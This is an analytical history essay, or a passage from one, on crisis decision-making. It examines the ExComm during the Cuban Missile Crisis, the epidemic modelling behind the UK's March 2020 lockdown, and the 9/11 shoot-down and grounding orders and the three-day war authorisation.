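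Sheldon Stern was the historian at the Kennedy Library and the first person outside the ExComm to hear the tapes. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he compares them with the memoir claim by claim. On the first day, Robert Kennedy warned that bombing the missile sites and airports would "kill an awful lot of people". The biographer Arthur Schlesinger took this as evidence that Kennedy was a dove, and Cohn also reads it as a moral and political caution. According to Stern, the context shows that Kennedy was calling the bombing inadequate and arguing for a full invasion. Late in the second week, Kennedy suggested that it might be better to begin by knocking out the missiles than to confront the Soviets at sea.

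Stern corrects other parts of the memoir too:

- The morality of a surprise attack did not dominate the first week's discussions, although Robert Kennedy did raise it.
- Rusk did not frequently miss meetings. He attended 19 of the 20 that Kennedy recorded.
- Robert Kennedy claimed that he had suggested answering only the Friday letter. Stern calls this a myth meant to conceal the trade, which the president chose against almost unanimous advice.

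Stern also disputes that McNamara became the blockade's strongest advocate, because McNamara kept calling for a full invasion. Yet at the 20 October meeting McNamara presented evidence for the blockade. He may have supported it as a first step, with an invasion in reserve. Kennedy saw the blockade as a way to press Khrushchev to stop work on the missiles, and meant to turn to air strikes, perhaps with an invasion, only if the blockade failed.

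The tapes also have limits. Welch and Blight point out that they cover only some of the Cabinet Room discussions and that parts are unintelligible. The president knew the recorder was running, and his brother may have known too. No recording exists of the president's private talks with his brother and Sorensen, so Robert Kennedy could have been more cautious there than he was in the meetings. But that would not make the memoir's description of the meetings accurate.

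Bernstein finds errors in the memoir, and he also thinks the discussions themselves were poor. The members never systematically examined why Khrushchev had sent the missiles. They mostly suspected a move connected with Berlin, and hardly considered that he might want to protect Cuba or respond to the American missiles in Turkey. At one point Kennedy compared the Soviet deployment to putting American missiles in Turkey, apparently forgetting that the United States had already done so.

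### Whether Kennedy had already decided

Cohn argues that Kennedy chose the blockade early and used the ExComm to build support for it. On 3 October, before anyone had photographed the missiles, the navy began moving ships into position for a possible blockade. Kennedy asked his brother and Sorensen to "pull the group together" while the members were still debating. On 21 October each member brought a written recommendation, and Kennedy refused to collect them. When an aide asked what he would do without a consensus, he said he would make his own decision. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who favoured a strike, found the meetings repetitive and leaderless.

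This evidence is good for the later days but weak for the first two. On 16 October Kennedy spoke in favour of bombing, although he also asked about the dangers of a blockade. The navy's preparations show only that a blockade was possible, and existing plans included one only alongside a strike or an invasion. Cohn also gives two dates for the request to pull the group together, 18 and 19 October. If the later date is right, the ExComm debated for about a day and a half after the request, not three days as she says.

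Kennedy's shift therefore came while his advisers were developing the blockade as a separate option. Their arguments could well have influenced him, but nobody can prove it because he was also consulting people outside the group. Bruce Allyn, James Blight and David Welch, three scholars quoted by Cohn, think the ExComm was central in forming the options and largely irrelevant by 27 October. Their view fits the record better than either extreme. From about 19 October, the group was probably useful to Kennedy mainly for political reasons, because he needed the military and the rest of the government behind him. On 22 October he told the members to "sing one song".

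### What the group did not know

The table compares what American officials believed with what historians have since learned, drawing on Morgan, Bernstein and notes in the volume that contains Cohn's chapter.

| Question | What American officials believed | What later evidence indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | 10,000 to 16,000 | About 43,000 |
| Short-range nuclear warheads in Cuba | They did not presume there were any | 104 |
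| Soviet missiles able to reach the United States from Soviet soil | About 75 | Probably 20 to 44 |
| Who ordered the U-2 shootdown | Moscow, for reasons nobody could explain | Officers in Cuba, against Khrushchev's instructions |

The 104 short-range, or tactical, warheads were meant to fight off an invasion. Eighty were for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and six for coastal missiles, and the other six were bombs. American officials had assumed that the medium-range missiles had warheads nearby, but not that these other weapons did. They had at least one clue, because intelligence had spotted a Luna launcher, which could fire either nuclear or conventional warheads (National Security Archive, 2012). A Soviet general revealed that the tactical warheads had been in Cuba at a 1992 conference in Havana, astonishing McNamara, who was there.

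An air strike would probably have led to an invasion. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), McNamara said landings could begin within seven days of the first attack. The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion, even if no nuclear weapons were used. That figure may well have been too low, since officials had counted fewer than half of the Soviet troops. On 2 November Taylor told Kennedy that the invasion plans were adequate as long as the other side used no battlefield nuclear weapons.

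It is much less clear whether Soviet officers would have used them. The historian Sergey Radchenko concludes in *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas) that General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, probably never had authority to fire them on his own. A draft instruction of 8 September would have allowed him to fire them in response to a landing, but nobody signed or sent it. On 22 October Moscow apparently prohibited any use of nuclear weapons. A Soviet commander, Beloborodov, later said that only "madmen" could start a nuclear war, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

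But Moscow had also prohibited firing at U-2s, and officers fired anyway because they thought an invasion was coming. With American troops landing and communications perhaps broken, a prohibition would have been a weak safeguard. An air strike therefore carried a serious risk of nuclear war, though no one can quantify it. This was the strike's greatest danger, and the ExComm did not know about it when it rejected the strike.

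### Luck and the submarine B-59

The blockade was also dangerous, and Kennedy could not control some of the risks. Four Soviet submarines, each with one nuclear torpedo, had sailed for Cuba, and the American navy was forcing them to the surface with small signalling charges. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but Morgan finds no evidence that it reached the submarine captains. When McNamara pressed Admiral George Anderson, the navy's chief, about the navy's procedures, Anderson told him they were none of his business. After that, the navy briefed McNamara every half hour.

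On the night of 27 October the Soviet submarine B-59 had to surface to recharge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022) has published the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was on board. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, blinded the men with searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. Arkhipov said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could have believed he was under attack, dived and then used his weapons. He did not mention the nuclear torpedo or his own part in what happened.

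Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, later gave a more dramatic account, in which Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway. In his account, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on B-59, remembered Savitsky shouting that they would "blast them now", then controlling himself and deciding to surface after consulting two other officers. Peace News compared Orlov's account with those of two other crew members and found that all three place the order before the submarine surfaced, which does not fit Ketov's version. None of these men witnessed the exchange on the conning tower.

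Recent scholars doubt the popular story that Arkhipov alone saved the world. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea* (Voorhees, 2023) compares nine published accounts and finds many contradictions. Voorhees argues that no single participant deserves credit for saving the world and that the peaceful ending was not due to good luck. Radchenko agrees with another historian that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". The commanders' draft report of December 1962 omits the incident, but that proves little, because the Archive's researchers believe the commanders meant to keep it secret.

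Luck played a part even without B-59. Bernstein lists a test launch of a long-range missile from California during the crisis, which Soviet observers could have taken for an attack, and the flight of American fighters with nuclear weapons to help the U-2 over Soviet territory. The leaders' caution also mattered. Kennedy did not retaliate for Anderson's death, and Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro hinted at a nuclear strike. Their restraint meant that a mistake could happen without starting a war. An air strike would have made that much less likely, because Soviet soldiers would already have been dying.

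## How epidemic models shaped the United Kingdom's lockdown decision of March 2020

SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, first met about the new virus spreading in China on 22 January 2020. On 23 March Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced a lockdown, ordering the whole population to stay at home. The government's scientists could not observe the epidemic directly, because Britain tested few people and patients who reached intensive care had usually caught the virus about two weeks before. They relied on epidemic models, which calculate how an infection spreads and how many people it will put in hospital. For most of the period before the lockdown, the estimates suggested that the peak was months away. In mid-March the estimates changed within days, and the government changed its strategy.

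### From infections to hospital beds

The main input of an epidemic model is the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. Its speed also depends on the generation time, *g*, the average number of days between catching the virus and passing it on. If everyone passed it on exactly *g* days after catching it, cases would multiply by *R* every *g* days, and the doubling time would be *g* ln 2/ln *R*. With *R* at 2.4 and *g* at 6.5 days, the doubling time is 5.1 days.

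In reality some people pass the virus on sooner than average, and these early infections speed up the epidemic. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution, the doubling time becomes *g* ln 2/(*R* − 1), or 3.2 days with the same two numbers. Two modellers who agreed on both averages could therefore differ by almost two days on the doubling time. The best way to settle the doubling time is to count cases reliably for a few weeks, which Britain could not do in early March.

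To estimate the consequences of infections, a model needs the infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die), the share who need a hospital bed or critical care, and the length of their stay. It then produces curves of infections, occupied beds and deaths under different policies. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) distinguishes between using such curves as forecasts, which estimate what will happen, such as next week's case numbers, and as scenarios, which explore what would happen if the government took a certain step, or none. Hallett found that ministers often mistook scenarios for forecasts.

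### What Report 9 assumed and projected

The best-known scenarios came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which published its ninth report on the virus on 16 March. Report 9 simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces. These were its main assumptions:

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Reproduction number | 2.4, with values from 2.0 to 2.6 also tested |
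| Generation time | 6.5 days |
| Doubling time early in the epidemic | 5 days |
| Infection fatality rate | 0.9 per cent |
| Infected people who need hospital | 4.4 per cent |
| Hospital patients who need critical care | 30 per cent |
| Critical care patients who die | 50 per cent |

If neither the government nor the public did anything, the model projected that 81 per cent of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and 510,000 would die. A rough calculation gives a similar death toll: 81 per cent of 65 million people is about 53 million infections, and a fatality rate of 0.9 per cent would mean about 470,000 deaths. Critical care beds would run out as early as the second week of April, and demand would peak at over 30 times the supply.

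The team then compared two strategies. Under mitigation, the government would slow the epidemic without stopping it, by isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s away from others. This would halve deaths and cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds. But about 250,000 people would still die, and demand would reach at least eight times what hospitals could manage even with extra beds. Under suppression, the government would push *R* below 1, which required everyone to reduce their contacts and probably meant closing schools. The measures would have to last until a vaccine was ready, perhaps 18 months or more. Alternatively, the government could switch them on and off as critical care admissions rose and fell, and they would then apply about two-thirds of the time.

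Ministers learned little from the famous figure of 510,000 deaths. Hallett says in her statement on her inquiry's report that all four governments in the United Kingdom already knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80 per cent of people caught the virus. At a fatality rate of 1 per cent, that also means over 500,000 deaths. The new information was about hospital beds. Ferguson's team wrote that it had come to favour suppression only in the previous few days, after data from Italy and Britain doubled the expected need for critical care and the National Health Service (NHS) became surer of how many beds it could add.

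### Why the first strategy looked safe

The government's first plan was to contain early outbreaks by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Once the virus was spreading widely, the government would move to a "delay" phase and flatten the peak so that hospitals could cope. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, called this plan "single wave, herd immunity by September" in the contents list of his *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry* (2023).

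Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that each new case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. The share required is 1 − 1/*R*, or 58 per cent when *R* is 2.4. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, denied on 15 March that herd immunity was the government's goal, and Cummings accuses Johnson of later pretending that the plan had never involved a single peak. Whatever ministers intended, most people would have caught the virus under a plan that slowed the epidemic without stopping it.

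Such a plan could work only if the peak was far off and low enough for hospitals to cope, and Britain had little information about either. It tested mainly travellers and hospital patients, and on 12 March it stopped testing people at home with mild symptoms. Scientists could still estimate hidden infections from deaths, but the estimate depended heavily on how quickly infections were doubling. If 0.9 per cent of infected people die, about three weeks after infection, one death today implies about 110 infections three weeks ago. Those infections would have grown 18-fold, to about 2,000, if they doubled every five days, and 128-fold, to about 14,000, if they doubled every three. Britain had reported about ten deaths by 13 March, which would imply about 20,000 infections at the slower rate or 140,000 at the faster one.

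SAGE's minutes show that it assumed the epidemic was growing at the slower pace. On 10 March it thought Britain was four to five weeks behind Italy, and on 16 March it still put the doubling time at five to six days. The true gap was nearer two weeks, since Italy had reported 366 deaths by 8 March and Britain reached 335 on 23 March.

The error mattered because it made delay seem less harmful than it was. Over a week's delay, 20,000 infections would grow to about 53,000 if they doubled every five days, but to about 101,000 if they doubled every three.

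The delay between infection and critical care makes the difference larger. Even if a lockdown stopped every new infection at once, the number of patients in critical care would keep rising for about two weeks as people already infected fell ill. In that time it would grow sevenfold at the slower pace and 25-fold at the faster. If patients filled a tenth of critical care beds on the day of the lockdown, they would later fill 70 per cent of them at the slower pace, but need two and a half times the total at the faster. A government that assumed the five-day doubling time could therefore think it still had time to act when it was already too late to keep patient numbers within capacity.

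Some advisers also saw reason to wait because they feared that people would tire of restrictions introduced too early and comply less when the measures mattered most. Hallett cites advice on this "behavioural fatigue" as an example of unclear accountability, because several behavioural science teams were working in different parts of government.

### Four days in March

SAGE met on Friday 13 March. According to its minutes, data were reaching the modellers five to seven days late, so Britain probably had more cases than expected and might be further along the epidemic curve. But SAGE's estimate of the time to the peak stayed broadly the same. The minutes also record unanimous agreement that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak later.

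At a meeting of scientific advisers that day, David Halpern, head of the Behavioural Insights Team, wrote "We are not ready" in capital letters on a piece of paper. Ben Warner, a data scientist in Downing Street, crossed out "not ready" and wrote an expletive instead. In the Jersey Evening Post's *No 10 adviser penned graphic note on UK's readiness for Covid* (2023), Halpern recalls seeing "a cracking in the confidence" on people's faces and says others there also thought the government should pursue suppression.

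Halpern's memory is consistent with the minutes, since someone can expect a second peak and still want to suppress the first. But a minister who read only the minutes would not have learned that some people in the room had lost faith in the strategy. Cummings told members of Parliament in 2021 that, on the evening of the meeting, the deputy cabinet secretary, Helen MacNamara, came into the prime minister's office and warned his advisers that there was no plan and that the country was heading for disaster.

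On Saturday Cummings and a few others met Johnson in his office and worked through a new strategy on whiteboards, photographs of which appear in BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. One graph showed that more than 100,000 people would die in hospital corridors if the virus ran its course without restrictions. Another showed a lockdown slowing the growth. Cummings's list of those present includes no minister except Johnson, and it omits both Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer. On Sunday Cummings sent Johnson a message saying that Vallance now supported the plan, which they would never call "Plan B". BBC News reports that Cummings described it as moving "through the gears" to prevent the collapse of the NHS and gain time to expand it.

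SAGE changed its advice on Monday 16 March. It called for more social distancing as soon as possible, citing data that included NHS critical care capacity. That evening Johnson asked everyone to avoid non-essential contact and travel, to work from home if they could, and to stay away from pubs and theatres. If one person in a household had symptoms, the whole household was to stay at home for 14 days. The police could not enforce any of this advice.

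Report 9 came out the same day, two days after Johnson's advisers had drawn their graphs. Its publication therefore cannot have started the process, although many accounts treat the report as the cause of the change. Imperial's earlier results may well have contributed, because its team belonged to SPI-M-O, the group of modellers that reported to SAGE.

The dates also raise doubts about Vallance's later testimony that a three-day doubling time changed SAGE's advice. SAGE's minutes of 16 March give a doubling time of five to six days, and Report 9 assumed five. The shortage of beds probably did more to change the advice that day than the speed of the epidemic.

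### The week before the legal order

Johnson did not impose a lockdown for another seven days. On 18 March SAGE advised the government to close schools, but thought that the measures already announced would have a significant effect if people followed them. There was some reason to wait and see, since a legal lockdown would do great harm and might prove unnecessary. But the effect would not show up in hospitals for about two weeks. Until then, officials had to judge from indirect signs, such as how many people were still using public transport.

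The signs were mixed, and the government added measures one at a time. It announced school closures on 18 March and on 20 March told pubs, restaurants, gyms and cinemas to shut. On Sunday 22 March Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Johnson that shopping areas had been busy that weekend and that many Londoners found the advice unclear or were ignoring it. By the next day SAGE had evidence that the reproduction number was higher than it had expected. COBR, the committee of ministers and officials that handles emergencies, decided on the lockdown, and Johnson announced it on television that evening.

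The government also reorganised how it made decisions that week. On 13 March Mark Sedwill, the cabinet secretary, had advised Johnson to set up four groups of ministers, for health, public services, the economy and international matters. They began work on 16 March. Hancock chaired the health group, so he was leading the scrutiny of his own department. Also on 16 March, a basic data dashboard replaced the written reports. A more capable digital version followed on 24 March, the day after the lockdown.

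How much harm the extra week did is disputed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry estimate of 23,000 deaths suggests it did a great deal. But the statistician Simon Wood has argued from death records that fatal infections were already falling before 23 March. If he is right, the earlier measures and people's own caution had already done much to reduce infections before the legal order. That would weaken the case for the order itself, but not the case for acting sooner, because the measures of 16 March would also have done more good a week earlier. Hallett thinks the country might conceivably have avoided a mandatory lockdown if those measures had been introduced then.

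### Good advice, unclear aims

Hallett thinks highly of SAGE's advice but is more critical of how the government requested and used it. The scientists often did not know what ministers were trying to achieve or which measures they would refuse to consider. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told Hallett that SPI-M-O was "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail" because he was unsure whether such measures were politically acceptable.

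Cummings blames the experts, saying that public health specialists were overwhelmingly hostile to lockdown in February and March and that most supported it only afterwards. His account and Edmunds's can both be true. Scientists may have neglected lockdown because they expected ministers to reject it, and ministers may have ignored it because no scientist was proposing it. In February, Downing Street could have broken this deadlock by asking scientists a clear question about lockdown.

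Advice mostly went one way, from SAGE to ministers. Vallance and Whitty briefed ministers but did not tell SAGE what ministers had said, which protected the scientists from political pressure but left them unsure how their work was used. SAGE's minutes gave a consensus view and left out dissent. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in SPI-M-O, objected that a single view gives ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who received several opinions would ask which one to trust and end up relying on one person.

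Hallett largely agrees with Van-Tam, though she wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and to set out a range of options. One participant estimated that reaching a consensus took two days at most, which Hallett considers time well spent. Even so, a two-day delay mattered in mid-March. If infections double every three days, they grow by 59 per cent in two days. Ministers could easily have lost more than two days choosing between rival experts, but a short note of the disagreement would have taken almost no time to write.

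The quality of advice also depends on whether the person receiving it understands it. Vallance wrote in his diary in July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". This is only indirect evidence about March, and Vallance also said that Johnson was not uniquely bad at such things. Johnson said that Vallance and Whitty had presented the science very well.

Nobody produced comparable estimates of the economic cost. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said the department had no ready-made tools for a pandemic and never estimated the cost of a lockdown, or of not having one. She argued that too much was unknown, including how people would behave. Epidemiologists faced the same uncertainty and published ranges, so it better explains why a single figure was impossible than why the Treasury offered no scenarios. As a result, ministers had detailed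 projections of deaths and hospital beds but nothing similar for jobs or schooling. They still told the public they were "following the science", using a version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April.

### The sidelined Cabinet and the missing way out

The Cabinet, Britain's committee of senior ministers, is supposed to make the most important decisions together, but it did not discuss the first lockdown until after Johnson had announced it. Hallett argues that Johnson might have found decisions easier and acted sooner if he had used the Cabinet as more than a formality.

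The ministers involved disagree about how far this criticism is fair:

- Johnson said that the Cabinet took "numerous key decisions" and that he was clear it should discuss every major one.
- Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, also called it the place where ministers made the key decisions.
- Michael Gove, who ran the Cabinet Office, conceded that it should sometimes have been involved earlier, and said that speed was part of the reason.
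- Sedwill, a civil servant, recalled having to remind Johnson to include the Cabinet while a decision was still taking shape.

Johnson also changed his view of the wider system. In writing he called its structures "effective, strong and resilient", but at the hearing he said they were "all too diffuse".

The evidence that the Cabinet was sidelined is strong, but it is less clear that including it would have brought the lockdown forward. The Welsh Cabinet was fully involved throughout, yet Wales locked down on the same day as England, and Hallett also criticises the Welsh government for its slow response in January and February. She accepts that consulting the large British Cabinet could slow decisions at the start of an emergency. In Scotland, a smaller group was able to decide quickly. The Scottish Cabinet agreed on 17 March to think further about closing schools, and by the next day the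 first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, and her deputy had settled the matter between themselves.

A broader discussion might have improved the plan more than its timing. None of the four governments had worked out how to end the lockdown, although Report 9 had warned that the measures might have to last until there was a vaccine. On 23 April Scotland published a framework for weighing the different harms, and the next day Wales published one for easing restrictions. In London four ministers agreed on how to ease the lockdown, and the Cabinet saw the plan only the day before it was published.

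Cummings agrees with Hallett that better preparation could have made the first lockdown unnecessary, but he has little respect for her inquiry. After its report appeared, the BBC quoted him calling the system "devoted to anti-learning and covering up for official failure".

### Italy, Sweden and New Zealand

Other governments had much of the same evidence and made different choices. Italy acted mainly on what its doctors could see. It sealed off 11 towns in late February, then Lombardy and other northern areas on 8 March, and the whole country a day later, when it had reported 463 deaths. Britain locked down with 335 reported deaths, so by that measure it acted slightly earlier in its epidemic than Italy. But Italy was the first European country to be hit hard, and Britain had two weeks to watch Italian hospitals fill up.

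Sweden relied mostly on advice. It moved teaching for older pupils and students online and limited public gatherings, but kept schools open for younger children. Its Public Health Agency, which led the response, was sceptical of the models. Researchers at Uppsala University and elsewhere adapted Imperial's approach to Sweden and projected about 96,000 deaths under the country's existing policy. Sweden had reported fewer than 6,000 by the end of July. Swedes had cut their contacts considerably without orders, and Ferguson told the British inquiry that very few models try to predict how people will change their behaviour. Sweden's first wave still killed far more people than those of its Nordic neighbours. A Swedish commission concluded in 2022 that the voluntary approach had been broadly right but that the country should have taken stronger action early.

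New Zealand announced its lockdown on the same day as Britain, 23 March, when it had 102 known cases and no deaths, compared with 6,650 known cases in Britain. New Zealand had already closed its borders to almost all foreigners, which its isolation made easier, and it aimed to eliminate the virus. Two days before the announcement, the government had published a scale of four alert levels and the restrictions at each, so New Zealanders knew what would come after the strictest level before they entered it. By 8 June the country had no known active cases, and it lifted almost every restriction except those at the border.

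## Orders given in minutes and laws passed in days after the attacks of September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen men from al Qaeda, an Islamist terrorist network, hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Officials had minutes to decide whether to shoot down hijacked airliners and whether to ground all other flights. Three days later Congress authorised a war, and within seven weeks it had rewritten much of the law on surveillance.

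### How news of a hijacking was meant to travel

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled civil air traffic, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, guarded the airspace. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, describes how the two were supposed to work together in a hijacking. The pilot would report it by radio or by setting the plane's transponder, which broadcasts its identity, to a special code. The controller would tell a supervisor, who would pass the report up the chain to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters in Washington. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for fighters, and the command centre would ask the defence secretary's office for approval. NORAD would then pass the order to a regional air defence sector, whose pilots would follow the airliner five miles behind.

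On 11 September the hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the four planes, and they did not intend to land. All four planes flew in airspace monitored by the Northeast Air Defense Sector, which was based in upstate New York. The table shows when the sector learned about each plane.

| Flight | FAA staff suspect a hijacking | The sector hears | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
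| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | About 9:20 | 9:34, and only that it was missing | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

The sector got nine minutes' warning of American 11 because controllers in Boston ignored the procedure. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking by 8:32 but did not ask the Pentagon for fighters, so Boston phoned the sector itself. The sector's commander asked his superior, General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch. Arnold told him to go ahead, saying "we'll get authorities later", but the fighters were still on the ground when the plane hit.

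Reports about the other flights were held up at different points. A manager in New York tried to report United 175 to regional managers, who were busy discussing a hijacked plane and refused to be disturbed. Controllers in Indianapolis thought American 77 had crashed, and their report took 15 minutes to get from the regional office to headquarters. The sector learned only by chance that American 77 was missing, during a call about American 11, which the FAA wrongly believed was still flying towards Washington. Fighters from Virginia had already taken off because of that mistake, and a muddled flight plan sent them over the ocean.

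FAA headquarters knew about United 93 for 29 minutes before it crashed. At 9:36 controllers in Cleveland offered to call a nearby military base, but the FAA's Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, told them that people well above them had to make that decision. At 9:49 the Command Center asked headquarters about fighters and was told that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters asked the military for help with the flight.

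A message relayed through a long chain of people is often delayed, even when each person is usually prompt. If five people must relay it and each does so promptly four times out of five, it gets through without delay only about a third of the time. Conference calls might have bypassed this chain, but the FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each set up their own. The Pentagon's operators had trouble finding secure phone numbers for the FAA, whose representative joined the Pentagon's call 48 minutes late and had no responsibility for hijackings.

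### The shoot-down order

Only the president or the defence secretary could order the military to shoot down an airliner. President Bush was in Florida that morning, and his phone line to the White House shelter kept cutting out. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, went to the Pentagon car park to help with the rescue and did not join the military's conference call until shortly before 10:30.

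Vice-President Cheney reached the shelter's conference room at about 9:58. He and Bush told the Commission that they spoke soon afterwards and that Bush approved shooting down hijacked planes. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, remembered hearing Cheney's side of such a call, but no surviving document records it. The call matters because the vice-president is not in the military chain of command. Some time between 10:10 and 10:15 an aide told Cheney that a plane was 80 miles away, and Cheney authorised fighters to engage it. He did so again when the aide said it was 60 miles away. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, then suggested checking with Bush, who confirmed the order in a call that began at 10:18.

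The plane was United 93, which had crashed at 10:03. The Secret Service was getting its reports from the FAA, which may have been watching a display of the plane's projected path.

The sector received the order at 10:31 in an instant message from Arnold's staff, twenty minutes after telling the pilots over Washington that they had "negative clearance to shoot". The sector's commander did not pass the new order on. He later said he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his officers did not know how pilots should act on it. According to American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*, military officials said that the pilots had no specific targets and that nobody could tell them to shoot down just any commercial plane. RFE/RL reported that General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when he testified, also blamed policy, because the military's role had long been to stop attacks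 from outside the country.

At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order and that he understood they had already "taken a couple of aircraft out". In fact, the pilots under NORAD's control had not received the order and had not shot down any aircraft. But another group of fighters was taking off from Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Their commander had heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air. He contacted the Secret Service, and an agent relayed instructions said to come from Cheney. The commander sent pilots up "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot, so the armed fighters over Washington were operating under two different sets of rules. Bush and Cheney told the Commission they had not known about the Andrews fighters, and it found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew either.

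The sector's hesitation may have been wise. At about 10:30, people in the shelter received a report of another hijacked plane only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave the order to take it out. The aircraft was a medical helicopter, and American pilots might have killed its crew if his orders had reached them as quickly as he believed.

The delay would have mattered if United 93 had kept flying. The Commission estimated that the plane would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the sector received the order. NORAD officials insisted that they would have stopped the plane, but they had wrongly testified that the FAA told them about the hijacking at 9:16, 12 minutes before the hijackers attacked the crew.

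### The order to land every aircraft

At 9:25 a manager at the Command Center asked headquarters whether to stop all take-offs nationwide. While executives discussed it, the Command Center gave the order. At 9:42 its staff learned from the news that a plane had struck the Pentagon, and Ben Sliney, the national operations manager, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. It was his first day in the job, according to Humphries's *Decisions Decisions*. About 4,500 planes landed without incident, and the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021) records that the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16.

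The Department of Transportation at first credited its secretary, Norman Mineta, with grounding all traffic at 9:25. But AIN (2007), an aviation news publication, points out that the New York control centre had begun halting departures at 9:06. AIN describes staff at the Command Center improvising with common sense and whatever information they had.

Sliney could talk directly to the control centres that had to carry out his order, and their staff landed planes every day. He didn't need to know which planes the hijackers controlled, because he was ordering all of them to land. If he was wrong, the order would cost the country a lot of money and strand many travellers but kill nobody, whereas a mistaken shoot-down could kill everyone on board an airliner. The contrast between the two orders is therefore good evidence for letting junior officials take familiar, reversible steps, but much weaker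 evidence for letting them decide when to use lethal force.

Junior officials did not always use the freedom they had. At 9:07 Boston Center asked the Command Center to have pilots secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that the Command Center did so. Several FAA officials thought such warnings were the airlines' job. Ed Ballinger, a dispatcher at United Airlines, began warning his flights on his own initiative at 9:19. His message reached United 93 at 9:24, and the puzzled pilot asked him to confirm it. The hijackers attacked at 9:28. A warning at 9:07 would have given the crew 21 minutes instead of four.

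### Three days to authorise a war

The law that authorised the war began as a White House draft, which congressional leaders received on 12 September. They negotiated the wording with the president's lawyers and bypassed the committees that would normally examine a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007). The draft would have let the president use force against those responsible for the attacks, and also "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". That second power had no limit of time or place and could have covered almost any enemy.

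Congress's negotiators removed it. The final Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) covers only the nations, organisations or persons that the president "determines" planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. But the preamble gained a statement that the president already had constitutional authority to act against international terrorism, which Bush cited when he signed the law. Tom Daschle, then the Senate majority leader, wrote in 2005 that minutes before the vote the administration also asked to add "in the United States and" after "appropriate force". He said he refused because the change could have given the president sweeping powers over Americans at home. The request does not appear in the official record of the debate.

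On Friday 14 September the Senate passed the resolution 98 to 0 and agreed to hold no more votes until the middle of the next week, so any House amendment would have delayed the law for days. The House allowed five hours of debate, rejected John Tierney's motion to require a presidential report every 60 days, and voted 420 to 1 in favour.

Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, backed the resolution as "the only option we are offered" but warned that, unless Congress defined the enemy, nobody could know when the war was over (Congressional Record, 2001). Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, cast the only vote against. She accepted that the resolution would pass and that the president could wage war without it, but in *Against HJ Resolution 64* she asked her colleagues to pause "just for a minute" and think through what they were doing. In a written statement, Lee (2024) compared the vote to the Tonkin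 Gulf Resolution of 1964, which preceded years of undeclared war in Vietnam. A week after the vote, Conyers (2001) defended her right to dissent in *In Support of Congresswoman Barbara Lee*, following reports of violent threats against her.

Congress probably had more time to authorize force than it took. On the night of the attacks, Rumsfeld told Bush that major strikes could take up to 60 days to assemble. General Tommy Franks, who would command the war, had no ready plan for eliminating al Qaeda in Afghanistan, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Wartime*. American bombing did not begin until 7 October, so another week of drafting would have hindered the armed forces little or not at all. A fast vote may have helped show allies and enemies that the country was united, but Pakistan had agreed to all seven American demands by 14 September, before Bush had signed anything.

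### Twenty-five years with the same text

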